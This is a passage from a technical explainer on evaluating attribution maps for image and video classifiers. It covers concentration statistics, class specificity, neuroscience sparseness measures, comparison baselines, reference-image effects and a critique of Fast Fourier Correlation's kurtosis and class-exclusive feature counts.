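For a dog with pointed ears, e and d are both 1. The ears contribute 3 to the husky logit and −3 to the beagle logit, and the muzzle contributes 2 to both. The husky and beagle maps differ only in the sign of the ears' score, so taking absolute values makes them identical, although both still show the correct size of each contribution. Setting negative scores to zero, as Grad-CAM does, leaves the ears and muzzle in the husky map and only the muzzle in the beagle map.

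If these two breeds are the only classes, a map of the probability assigns the whole score for either breed to the ears, because the muzzle adds the same amount to both logits.

Maps that overlap heavily for two breeds may therefore describe the network accurately. The same overlap would be much more suspicious for a dog and a cat at opposite ends of a photograph, although even then the network might rely on the background for both.

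### Sparse across neurons or across stimuli

Neuroscientists have the same problem with a table in which each row is a stimulus and each column is a neuron. Population sparseness describes a row and is high when few neurons respond strongly to that stimulus. Lifetime sparseness, also called selectivity, describes a column and is high when that neuron responds strongly to few stimuli. Researchers have used kurtosis to measure both.

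Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, filled in such a table with the responses of 674 neurons to 806 photographs of objects. They recorded from a part of the brain involved in recognising objects in two macaques. The median excess kurtosis was 9.61 when computed across neurons for each photograph, but 1.88 when computed across photographs for each neuron, so the same data were much sparser across neurons than across photographs. They attributed this mainly to differences between neurons in how widely their responses varied.

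They also describe a case much like the fixed method. If 99 neurons fire at 10 spikes per second to every stimulus and one neuron fires at 100, population sparseness is high for every stimulus. The kurtosis of each row is 98.01, the highest possible for 100 values, yet you cannot tell from the activity which stimulus the animal is seeing. To guard against this, Lehky and colleagues repeated their analysis after dividing each neuron's responses by its average over all stimuli. This makes all 100 neurons in the imaginary case equal, which removes the apparent sparseness. In the real data, the median across neurons fell only to 7.98.

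A similar correction for attribution maps would subtract the average map over all target classes from each map. The fixed method's maps would then be zero everywhere, while the shifting method's maps would keep their peaks. But the average requires the maps for the other classes, so concentration computed after this correction is no longer a measure of one map.

The usual formulas also work on the columns of the attribution table. For the fixed method, the first column is 8, 8, 8, which has a Gini index of 0. For the shifting method, it is 8, 0, 0, which has an index of 0.67, the maximum for three values. Concentration across target classes therefore responds to a change of target, unlike concentration across positions, but it can't show that the scores moved to the right object.

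Lehky and colleagues note that experimenters and modellers in neuroscience had treated lifetime and population sparseness as interchangeable, and credit Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) with pointing out that the distinction matters. In simulated codes for natural images, lifetime kurtosis can be uncorrelated with population sparseness.

The two kinds of sparseness can also agree. Lehky, Sejnowski and Desimone (2005), in *Selectivity and sparseness in the responses of striate complex cells*, found that they were equal on average in a model of cells in the visual cortex, and called this property ergodicity. Franco and colleagues reported in 2007 that they were also equal in the monkey cortex, but the 2011 study rejected this conclusion using a much larger sample. In ferrets and rats, Berkes, White and Fiser found that both kinds decreased as the animals gained visual experience and increased under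 anaesthesia. So a correlation between the two is an empirical finding about a particular system and doesn't follow from the formula.

Researchers now also use kurtosis in both directions for artificial networks. *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding Accounts for Emergence of Complex Neural Response* computes it over all stimuli to measure a unit's selectivity and over all neurons to measure sparseness.

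### The class selectivity index

Another measure from neuroscience compares classes directly. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to ask whether the units of a network that respond mainly to one class are also the ones that matter most. For a convolutional network, a unit here means a whole channel. They averaged its activation map over all positions, and then over all test images of each class. The class selectivity index is

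SI = (μ_max − μ_−max)/(μ_max + μ_−max)

where μ_max is the unit's mean response to its preferred class and μ_−max is its mean response to all the other classes. A unit with a mean response of 0.9 to dogs and 0.1 to everything else has an index of 0.8. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Averaging a map over positions removes all information about concentration. On a 14 by 14 grid, a map with one cell at 196 and the rest at zero has the same average as a map with every cell at 1. An index based on these averages therefore cannot measure concentration, while the Gini index of a single map measures concentration but not class specificity.

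Morcos and colleagues then set each unit's activity to zero and measured how much the network's error grew. If selective units were especially important, removing them should have increased the error most. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They concede that a unit with a little information about many classes gets a low selectivity index, but they found similar results with mutual information, which does count such information.

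Removing single units has a weakness, however. If several units carry the same information, removing any one of them does little harm, even if the information is essential. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average index:

loss = classification error − α × average SI

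A negative α discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them. Discouraging selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2% for one network on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the researchers could reduce average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried.

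The network might have kept its selectivity in combinations of units, where the index wouldn't detect it. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this and concluded that their penalty suppressed selectivity more generally. But their result is about what a network needs to classify, so it doesn't bear directly on attribution maps. Grad-CAM weights channels differently for each class, so it could still produce different maps for "dog" and "cat" if no single channel preferred either animal, as long as the channels responded at different positions.

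Later researchers kept using the index, including the average over positions. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) tracks it as a standard ImageNet network trains, and *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) applies it to networks trained on unlabeled images.

Selective units can still matter as a group. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model whose units form brain-like regions for faces, bodies and scenes. Suppressing the 10% most face-selective units impaired face recognition, and activating the face region biased the model towards perceiving faces whatever the input. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because suppressing a whole group also removes the duplicates that can hide the effect of a single unit. In its review of this work, *Mechanistic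 Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats a unit's selectivity and its causal contribution as separate questions.

### Brain maps scored for activation and for specificity

*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) uses brain scans to compare maps of strong responses with maps of specific ones. The maps show which parts of the visual cortex respond to a concept such as "surfing", so their cells are voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) rather than positions in a photograph. Researchers usually look for voxels that respond strongly to pictures of the concept, but a voxel that responds to surfing pictures may be responding to water or people.

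BrainTRACE generates pictures of a concept and two kinds of control: pictures of related concepts, such as a beach or a man fishing, and edited copies with the concept removed and the rest of the picture nearly unchanged. A model trained on brain scans then predicts how each voxel would respond. The activation score is the voxel's average predicted response to pictures of the concept. To measure specificity, BrainTRACE subtracts from this score the response to the controls that excite the voxel most. It does this separately for each kind of control and averages the two results.

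The test covered 260 concepts on one person's data. With an earlier method based on activation, 73.4% of the regions responded strongly but not specifically to the concept. BrainTRACE, which ranks voxels by specificity, reduced this to 23%, partly because it reports no region when the specificity score is negative. The comparison favours BrainTRACE because the test uses the same kind of score as the ranking, though on new pictures. Specificity on measured scans was also higher with BrainTRACE (0.71) than with the earlier method (0.27).

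Scoring for specificity also gave smaller regions. For "child", almost all of an area that responds to bodies had high activation scores, but a much smaller part had high specificity scores. This is expected, because subtracting the controls lowers the score of every voxel that also responds to them. Golbari and colleagues illustrate the difference with maps for three concepts but give no measurements of area.

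However, choosing a smaller region did not make it specific. Another comparison used regions of fixed size, made up of each method's highest-ranking voxels. The table shows scores for generated pictures, averaged over each method's 50 best concepts.

| Ranking | Voxels | Activation | Specificity against related concepts | Specificity against edited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | 50 | 2.91 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
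| Highest activation | 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| BrainTRACE | 50 | 2.13 | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| BrainTRACE | 1,000 | 1.59 | 0.36 | 0.70 |

Two regions of 50 voxels have the same Gini index and the same entropy if each voxel in the map is treated as either on or off. But their specificity against related concepts was 0.08 when the voxels were ranked by activation and 0.68 when they were ranked by BrainTRACE. Even BrainTRACE's regions of 1,000 voxels were more specific than the 50-voxel regions with the highest activation. Within each ranking, specificity fell as the region grew, as expected when each added voxel ranks lower than those before it.

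A map can be specific to one concept and still overlap with the maps of similar concepts, as with the two dog breeds. The BrainTRACE maps for "human" and "animal" also share many voxels, though their patterns are distinct.

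## What a concentration score is compared with

If every pixel's score were drawn independently from an exponential distribution, the map's Gini index would be 0.50, so an index of 0.45 is not necessarily high. A raw score means little without the score of a comparison map, which is made in some simple way that an attribution method should improve on. Seven kinds of comparison map are useful.

| Comparison map | How to make it | What a clear difference from it rules out |
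|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Give every cell the same score | The map is flat |
| Random | Draw an independent random score for each cell | The map is as concentrated as noise |
| Shuffled | Move the method's own scores to random cells | The values alone explain a score for position |
| Centre-weighted | Put the highest scores in the middle | The map relies on objects being in the middle |
| Data-set average | Average the method's maps over many images | The method favours the same places in every image |
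| Edge detector | Mark sharp changes in brightness | The map only traces outlines |
| Untrained network | Apply the method to a network with random weights | The image and the architecture explain the map |

A shuffled map has the same Gini index, entropy and kurtosis as the original, so it is a useful comparison only for measures that depend on position, such as contiguity.

A class-agnostic method can pass all seven comparisons, because none of them involves a second target class.

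### Random maps differ from each other

The expected score of a random map depends on the distribution of the random numbers. The table gives values for large maps.

| Random scores | Gini index | Kurtosis | ln N minus entropy | Cells holding half the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.33 | 1.80 | 0.19 | 29.3% |
| Half-normal (absolute values of normal noise) | 0.41 | 3.87 | 0.28 | 23.9% |
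| Exponential | 0.50 | 9.00 | 0.42 | 18.7% |
| Normal noise with negative values set to zero | 0.71 | 5.41 | 0.98 | 12.0% |

A method with a Gini index of 0.45 scores higher than the first two kinds of noise and lower than the other two. The noise in the last row has the highest Gini index, but exponential noise has the highest kurtosis, so the most concentrated noise depends on which statistic is used. In a 7 by 7 map, exponential noise usually has a kurtosis well below 9, because 49 draws rarely include the extreme values that raise it.

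Some attribution methods have a natural reference score. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the gradient of a linear model is its weights, so a linear model with random weights gives a map of white noise. If the weights are normally distributed, the Gini index of their absolute values is 0.41, which is a fairer reference for a gradient map than the 0.33 of uniform noise.

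### Edge detectors and untrained networks

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image without using a network or a target class. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled some attribution maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" explains the resemblance between saliency maps and edge detector output with a small network that has one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLU units are active. In an even patch of sky, the pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so all pixels get the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

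To test larger networks, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, while guided backpropagation maps hardly did. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise the training images. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but in images of handwritten digits they still marked most of the digit.

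The same comparison works for concentration. If a method's maps have a Gini index of 0.7 on a trained network and 0.68 on an untrained one, training accounts for very little of the concentration. The rest comes from the images and the method's rules.

Researchers still use the randomisation test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but its results need careful interpretation. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that a method can score better by adding randomness to its maps. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves some statistics of the network's activations nearly unchanged, so noise-free maps can legitimately keep some resemblance to the originals.

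*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives an example of an edge detector producing a convincing but wrong explanation. In a modified set of handwritten digits, the brightness of the top left corner indicated the class, and the network relied heavily on that corner. The edge detector outlined the digit, as a person would expect, while an attribution method related to integrated gradients marked the corner.

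### READ and its centre control

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) used several comparison maps in one study. The method explains VideoMamba, a network that reads a video patch by patch and carries information along in a running state. The state that the classifier reads is a sum of contributions from all the patches. READ calculates each contribution and estimates its effect on the target logit, which gives a map over positions and frames.

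Trędowicz and colleagues measured concentration as the smallest share of cells that holds half the total absolute score. They measured contiguity by counting how many of the top sixteenth of cells had a neighbour in the same group. They compared READ with integrated gradients, Layer-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and MambaLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network. They also included a random map and a fixed centre map, neither of which uses the network or the target class.

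The table shows their results for Something-Something v2, a set of short videos of people handling objects. Faithfulness is the difference between the insertion and deletion scores. Pointing is the share of frames in which the highest score falls on an annotated hand or object. The last column gives the correlation between the maps for the network's top two classes.

| Map | Cells holding half the score | Contiguity | Faithfulness | Pointing | Correlation between classes |
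|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 36.4% | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Random | 29.3% | 0.21 | −0.031 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Layer-CAM | 17.6% | 0.77 | 0.302 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.8% | 0.51 | 0.217 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| MambaLRP | 6.6% | 0.87 | 0.474 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| READ | 1.9% | 0.90 | 0.390 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

READ's maps were the most concentrated on all three video collections. Depending on the collection, between 1.9% and 2.8% of the cells held half the score, while for MambaLRP the figure was never below 6.6% and reached 8.6%. READ also had the highest contiguity of the four methods, but the centre map scored the maximum of 1.00. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that neither concentration nor contiguity shows that a map is faithful.

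The random map's 29.3% is the value expected for uniform noise. With exponential noise it would have been 18.7%, only slightly above Layer-CAM's 17.6%. The random map's contiguity of 0.21 is also the value expected by chance on VideoMamba's 14 by 14 grid, where most cells have four neighbours. Smoothing the map would have raised its contiguity considerably.

Concentration ranked the methods differently from the other measures. MambaLRP was more faithful than READ, and integrated gradients responded most to the change of class, although two methods had more concentrated maps. Four methods are too few to establish a general relationship, and the top two classes probably share some of their evidence. When Trędowicz and colleagues used a random class instead of the runner-up, the correlation for MambaLRP fell to about −0.09, while Layer-CAM's stayed at 0.70. These correlations don't show whether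 the scores moved to the right evidence.

READ's concentration also comes partly from its design. In each block of the network, the method keeps only the 96 channels with the largest weights. It then reduces the score of any cell whose contributions from different blocks or channels cancel out. Trędowicz and colleagues credit these two steps with making the maps sparse. A weaker version of the second step gave higher faithfulness when they replaced the removed patches with a neutral value. When they left the patches out of the input instead, the weaker version improved the ranking of whole frames but not of patches.

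The study also shows why averaging a method's maps over a data set is useful, since the average would reveal a preference for one frame position that a single concentrated map cannot. In one of its two passes, VideoMamba processes the first frame last, just before the classifier reads the state, and this favours that frame regardless of its content. In one test on Kinetics-400, a collection of videos of human actions, the first of 16 frames had the highest score in 86.7% of videos for Layer-CAM, 67.0% for MambaLRP and 28.0% for READ, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

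Trędowicz and colleagues checked this by feeding the network pure noise. For the Something-Something v2 network, the correlation between a frame's score and its position in the sequence was −0.72 with MambaLRP and 0.07 with READ. On Kinetics-400, the bias was smaller with READ but still present, with a correlation of −0.29 compared with −0.51 for MambaLRP.

### Why the centre is hard to beat

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. In the table above, the centre map hit an annotated hand or object in 70% of frames, as often as integrated gradients and more often than Layer-CAM.

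*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) had already included this control in the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest point of a map lies on an object of the target class. Always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on VOC07, a set of photographs of everyday objects, but only 27.7% on COCO, where many images contain several kinds of object. On a harder subset of images, with small objects and at least one other class, the same strategy scored 42.6% on VOC07 and 19.4% on COCO.

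With one of the networks, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% on VOC07, slightly below the baseline of always pointing at the image centre. The best result on COCO was 53.8%, well below the centre baseline on VOC07 but nearly twice the one on COCO. Pointing scores from different datasets therefore can't be compared without their baselines. For a composite of four equal-sized photographs, the baseline is 25%, because an even map puts a quarter of its score on each photograph.

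A random map can also do well in a test based on the map's centroid, because the centroid of a noise map lies near the middle of the image, where the object usually is. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports a test on 1,000 images that replaced a box around each map's centroid and recorded the fall in the logit. The attribution methods did only slightly better than random noise.

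The centre is a poor guess in other settings. On COIN, a collection of instructional videos, Trędowicz and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring frame fell within the step the video was supposed to show. It did in 7.3% of videos for the centre map and 44–52% for the random map, so the centre map alone would have been a very easy baseline to beat.

### How preparation changes the score

Before anyone computes a Gini index, software usually turns the raw scores into a heatmap, and each step can change the result.

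How negative scores are handled matters most for noisy maps. In the table of random maps, normally distributed noise has a Gini index of 0.41 with absolute values and 0.71 with negative values set to zero. Taking absolute values can also hide differences between networks. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, the rank correlation between the old and new integrated gradients maps fell almost to zero with signed scores but stayed high with absolute scores.

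Colour images have three scores per pixel, which can be combined in several ways. If a pixel's scores are 3, −2 and −1, their sum is 0, their largest absolute value is 3, and the sum of their absolute values is 6. For independent normal noise in the three channels, taking the absolute value of the sum gives a Gini index of 0.41, while summing the absolute values gives about 0.24.

Resolution has an even larger effect. Averaging exponential noise from 224 by 224 pixels down to 7 by 7 cells reduces its Gini index from 0.50 to about 0.02, because each cell is the mean of 1,024 pixels. The index of a real map falls less, since its high scores tend to cluster. A comparison map must still go through the same averaging as the map under test.

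Enlarging a coarse map also changes its score. Suppose a 7 by 7 map has one bright cell away from the border. Linear interpolation turns the cell into a smooth bump, lowering the Gini index from 0.98 to 0.96 and kurtosis from 47 to 38. Almost any coarse map, including random noise, will have a contiguity close to 1 after enlargement, because interpolation gives neighbouring pixels similar values.

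Plotting software often clips the highest scores so that a few pixels don't dominate the colours. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* caps them at the 99th percentile. For exponential noise, this cap lowers kurtosis from 9 to 5.5 and the Gini index only from 0.500 to 0.495. To interpret a kurtosis value, a reader therefore needs to know whether the researcher clipped the map first.

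Researchers sometimes choose these steps to make a comparison fairer. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* blurs the noisy pixel-level maps, which slightly improves their pointing accuracy. It also widens the target area by 15 pixels to help a method whose maps are only 7 cells on the shorter side.

### How a null value creates concentration

Integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero when the null value, or reference image, is black. A reference of any other single colour gives a score of zero to pixels of that colour. In an example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale.

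The choice of reference can make an attribution map concentrated even when the network weights all pixels equally. Suppose 20% of an image's pixels are white, the rest are black, and a linear model gives every pixel the same weight. With a black reference, only the white pixels have nonzero scores, and the Gini index is 0.8. With a white reference, only the black pixels have nonzero scores, and the index is 0.2. With a mid-grey reference, all pixels have the same absolute score, so the index is 0.

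For integrated gradients, the difference between the image and the reference should serve as a separate comparison map. When Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, the integrated gradients maps for handwritten digits changed, especially in sign, but the digit's shape remained clearly visible. The effect was strongest for images like these, where the background is zero.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* discusses several alternatives to a single-colour reference. A blurred copy of the image gives low scores to pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise gives a low score to any pixel it happens to match, though averaging over many random references reduces this. Expected gradients averages over images from the training data. According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), this often gives too much weight to irrelevant background,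 which would tend to make a map less concentrated.

Removal tests don't settle which reference to use, because they also need a null value to replace the removed pixels. In the tests on 1,000 images, references from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred reference did as well as these when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so a reference may do well partly because it matches how the test removes pixels.

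### Pixels, frequencies and the meaning of zero

Liu and colleagues base their preference for frequencies over pixels on a count of features. Removing one of n features should leave n − 1, but replacing a pixel with another value leaves n numbers. The two operations are equivalent, they say, only if the new value is truly neutral. A Fourier transform writes the image as a sum of waves:

X = Σ_i A_i e^(j(ω_i t + φ_i))

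Here A_i is the magnitude of a wave, ω_i its frequency and φ_i its phase. Setting A_i to zero removes one term from the sum. The other terms don't change, because the waves are orthogonal.

The same reasoning applies to pixels. Let u_i be an image that is 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. Any image is then a sum of such images:

X = Σ_i x_i u_i

The images u_i are orthogonal too. Setting x_i to zero removes that pixel's term and its power, x_i², and leaves the other terms unchanged. In both cases the network still receives n numbers, so neither operation removes a feature in the sense that Liu and colleagues require. Some networks do allow features to be removed. VideoMamba accepts a shorter sequence of patches, so Trędowicz and colleagues could remove patches without substituting a null value.

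The standard objection to blacking out pixels, that it can produce unnatural images, also applies to deleting frequencies. A photograph usually has some power at almost every frequency. Removing one strong frequency adds a faint pattern of stripes to the whole image, and removing many can cause blur and ripples around edges.

Pixels and waves still differ in what a value of zero means. For a pixel, it depends on the brightness scale and may mean black, or the mean colour if the software subtracts that first. For a wave, it means no variation at that frequency, and adding the same brightness to every pixel doesn't change this. The exception is the wave with a frequency of zero, which is the image's average brightness and so depends on the scale as a pixel does. Setting any other frequency to zero doesn't require choosing a neutral colour, but the resulting image can still be unnatural and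 the removal test can still produce artefacts.

Most of a photograph's energy is in relatively few frequencies, so deleting the weak ones can leave the picture recognisable, as in image compression. Blacking out the same number of pixels destroys much more of the picture, which complicates comparisons between frequencies and pixels.

Liu and colleagues included a useful control that ranks frequencies by their energy in the image, without using the network or the target class. On CIFAR-10, their own method had a removal score of 6.59 for one network and 6.76 for another. The energy ranking scored 6.34 and 6.26, and the best pixel-based method scored 2.87 and 3.00. The energy ranking therefore achieved roughly nine-tenths of their method's lead over the best pixel-based method without any attribution.

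## A study that measured both properties on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues gave each attribution method one score for concentration and one for specificity, based on the same maps. They use "concentration" to mean positional consistency and "specificity" to mean a count of class-exclusive features. Their own method, Fast Fourier Correlation, scored far higher than the pixel-based methods on concentration and about the same on specificity. Because of how they define the two terms, this is only indirect evidence that one property can change without the other.

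The study has also changed a lot between versions. *FreqX* (Liu, 2024) presented a different method, for networks that several parties train together without sharing their data. It already reported that deleting 10% of the frequencies, chosen by importance, completely changed the prediction of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, whereas it took more than 30% of the pixels to reduce the network's performance. A companion preprint, *Fast Fourier Correlation is a Highly Efficient and Accurate Feature Attribution Algorithm* (2025), reports both measurements for an earlier scoring rule called error response. The current version of the study repeats them with the rule described below.

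### How the method scores a frequency

Each frequency of an image is a wave with a certain direction and spacing. Low frequencies carry the general shapes and high frequencies the edges and fine detail, as *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) illustrates with a photograph of an ant. Fast Fourier Correlation scores the frequencies in four steps:

1. Choose a target output and compute the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from it.
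2. Keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the image by gradient descent to lower the loss. Liu and colleagues use five steps with a step size of 1,000.
3. Apply a Fourier transform to the original image and to the adjusted one.
4. Project each frequency of the adjusted image onto the same frequency of the original, and subtract the original magnitude.

With F for a frequency of the original image and F′ for the same frequency after the adjustment, the score is

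A = 2 Re(F × conj(F′)) / |F| − |F|

F and F′ are complex numbers, whose length is the wave's magnitude and whose angle is its phase. The function conj reverses the sign of the angle, and Re takes the real part. If δ is the change in phase, the formula simplifies to

A = 2|F′| cos δ − |F|

Suppose a wave has a magnitude of 10. It scores 14 if the adjustment strengthens it to 12 without changing its phase, −2 if the adjustment weakens it to 4, and 10 if it stays the same. A weak wave that doubles from 2 to 4 scores only 6, less than the unchanged strong wave.

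The reason becomes clear when D = F′ − F stands for the change:

A = |F| + 2 Re(D × conj(F)) / |F|

The first term is the wave's magnitude in the original image, and only the second depends on the network. Liu and colleagues subtract |F| once to correct for differences in scale, but the projection contains |F| twice, so one remains. With a very small step size, the method therefore ranks frequencies almost exactly by their energy.

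This helps explain why ranking by energy alone did nearly as well in the CIFAR-10 removal test. It may also help explain why the scores are stable, since a little noise hardly affects the strongest waves in a photograph. When Liu and colleagues added noise to ImageNet photographs, the sensitivity of the scores was 0.12 for ResNet-50 and 0.09 for ViT-B/32, a transformer, compared with 1.23 and 0.91 for integrated gradients.

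The network's contribution still matters. On ImageNet, the removal score rose quickly as the step size increased from 0.1, and it was higher than the score for the energy ranking. The number of steps had much less effect. A useful control would score the frequencies by the second term alone and repeat every measurement, including concentration and specificity.

### What Liu and colleagues counted

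Liu and colleagues used the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes. Each image has 224 by 224 pixels and three colour channels, which gives 150,528 features, whether these are pixel values or frequencies. The team tagged the above-average features of each map, so a feature can be tagged from 0 to 50 times per class. They took the kurtosis of what they call the high-score features.

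They counted a feature as class-exclusive if its tags had a mean of exactly 1/1,000 across the classes.

Fast Fourier Correlation had a kurtosis of nearly 1.8 on both networks, while the kurtosis of the pixel-based methods was at most 0.2 above that of a random map. Fast Fourier Correlation also had more than 3,000 class-exclusive features on both networks, which put it among the top three methods. Liu and colleagues conclude that important frequencies tend to appear in fixed positions and are about as class-specific as important pixels. They also take the higher kurtosis as a sign that the method filters out noise.

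*Fast Fourier Correlation is a Highly Efficient and Accurate Feature Attribution Algorithm* gives exact values for the scoring rule described earlier. The competing methods in the table include SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers of the network.

| Method | Kurtosis, ResNet-50 | Class-exclusive features, ResNet-50 | Kurtosis, ViT-B/32 | Class-exclusive features, ViT-B/32 |
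|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error response (frequencies) | 2.935 | 4,214 | 2.934 | 4,214 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.120 | 2,923 | 1.032 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.095 | 3,689 | 1.097 | 3,692 |
| Input times gradient | 1.052 | 1,511 | 1.173 | 3,315 |
| FullGrad | 1.038 | 3,705 | not tested | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Random | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Among the five pixel-based methods on ResNet-50, the two measurements are only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.3, though five methods are too few to show much. FullGrad has the second-lowest kurtosis of the five and the most class-exclusive features.

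The most surprising entry is 4,214, which appears for both networks. A convolutional network and a transformer are unlikely to agree to the exact feature if the tags depend much on what each has learned. Either someone copied the number by mistake, or the tags come almost entirely from the photographs. The second explanation is plausible because the error response also contains the magnitude of each frequency in the original image:

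score = |F(X × ∇X)| − |F(X)|

F(·) is the Fourier transform, X is the image and ∇X is the gradient of the loss. The nearly identical kurtosis values support the same conclusion. Running the method on an untrained network would show how much of both results depends on learning.

### What a kurtosis of 1.8 could mean

Liu and colleagues give no formula for kurtosis and don't say whether 1.8 is excess kurtosis. If it is ordinary kurtosis, it is the value for a flat distribution, in which every total within some range is equally common, and it would be odd to call that highly concentrated.

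About half of a random map's features score above its mean, so the number of images out of 50 in which a given feature does so behaves like the number of heads in 50 coin tosses. The table compares this with a hypothetical method that has perfect positional consistency, tagging the same quarter of the features in every image.

| Formula | Random tags | Same quarter tagged every time |
|---|---|---|
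| Kurtosis of all totals | 2.96 | 2.33 |
| Excess kurtosis of all totals | −0.04 | −0.67 |
| Excess kurtosis of above-average totals | 0.7 to 1.0 | undefined |
| Uncentred kurtosis of all totals, with averages | 1.08 | 4.00 |

The researchers can't have computed the kurtosis of all the totals, because a random map would then score 2.96 rather than 1.0 and would rank above a perfectly consistent one. Excess kurtosis of the above-average totals gives a random map a score close to 1.0 and fits the phrase "high-score features", but it is undefined for a perfectly consistent map, whose above-average totals all equal 50. Uncentred kurtosis also gives a random map a score close to 1.0, and it ranks the two maps correctly. The gap between frequencies and pixels would be real under either formula, but the meaning of its size would depend on which one the researchers used.

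A more direct measure would avoid the problem. For each pair of images in a class, one could compute the share of tagged features that they have in common and subtract the share expected by chance, given the number of tags. This measure has a clear zero and a clear maximum, and it increases only when tags fall on the same features more often.

Under any formula, a feature just above the mean counts as much as one a thousand times higher, so the kurtosis can't show whether single frequency maps are concentrated. To find out, the researchers could compute the Gini index of each map before tagging and average it over the images.

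### Why frequencies keep their positions when objects move

Dogs appear in different parts of different photographs, so the pixels that matter for "dog" also differ. Moving an object changes the phases of its frequency components but not their magnitudes. For example, if an object covers the first two pixels in a strip of four, the values are 1, 1, 0, 0, and the magnitudes of the four frequencies are 2, 1.41, 0 and 1.41. Moving the object one pixel to the right gives 0, 1, 1, 0, with the same four magnitudes.

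If the object takes each of the four possible positions once, wrapping around at the end of the strip, and we tag every value above the mean, each pixel is tagged twice and the frequencies are tagged 4, 4, 0 and 4 times. The frequencies are perfectly consistent and the pixels show no preference for any position, even though this example has no network, classes or attribution method.

Fast Fourier Correlation keeps the same property as long as the network responds to the moved object in the same way. The gradient then moves with the object, so F and F′ undergo the same phase shift, which cancels when the formula multiplies one by the conjugate of the other. This holds only approximately for real photographs, because objects also change in size and angle and the background doesn't move with them.

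Photographs themselves also have similar frequency spectra, with magnitude roughly inversely proportional to frequency. If this relationship were exact, the same frequencies, about a quarter of the total, would exceed the mean magnitude in every photograph. A method that tagged the strongest frequencies would then have perfect positional consistency both within and between classes.

Real photographs differ more than this. In the CIFAR-10 removal test, Liu and colleagues also ranked features by frequency alone, ignoring their strength in each image. This scored 2.79 for ResNet and 2.37 for VGG, far below the energy ranking. So which frequencies are strong in an image matters to the network, even if most photographs are strongest at low frequencies. The study's most important omission is the kurtosis for the energy ranking. If it were also near 1.8, the consistency would come mostly from the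 photographs rather than the network.

Two other controls would separate the effect of the coordinates from that of the method. The first treats 50 copies of a single photograph, each shifted by a different amount, as a class. Any advantage for frequencies must then come from the coordinates, since all the copies contain the same evidence. The second crops each photograph to its object and scales the crops to the same size. If this makes pixel-based methods much more consistent, differences in object position and size explain part of the gap.

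The researchers converted the maps of the pixel-based methods to frequencies by applying a Fourier transform to the scores, then ran the removal test on the results. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM's converted maps did best, with 3.23 for ResNet and 3.35 for VGG. They could have measured the kurtosis of the converted maps as a rougher check, although the transform of a pixel map doesn't really show how much each frequency contributed.

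Consistent frequencies may also be a weaker sign of shared evidence than consistent pixels would be. The method gives each frequency one score regardless of phase, but phase determines where the waves crest and therefore where the edges are. Two pictures can share all their high-scoring frequencies and look nothing alike. *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (2024) found that better-performing vision models rely more on phase, though still much less than people do. The scores therefore leave out information that the networks probably use.

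### How chance can produce class-exclusive features

The more than 3,000 class-exclusive features are about 2% of the 150,528 features, or roughly three per class. The real number of waves is probably half that, because the Fourier transform of an image contains every wave twice, at mirrored coordinates, and both copies get the same score. Networks need many more frequencies than this. Liu and colleagues found that preserving the decision for 80% of the images took 4% of the frequencies (about 6,000) for ViT-B/32 and 15% for ResNet-50.

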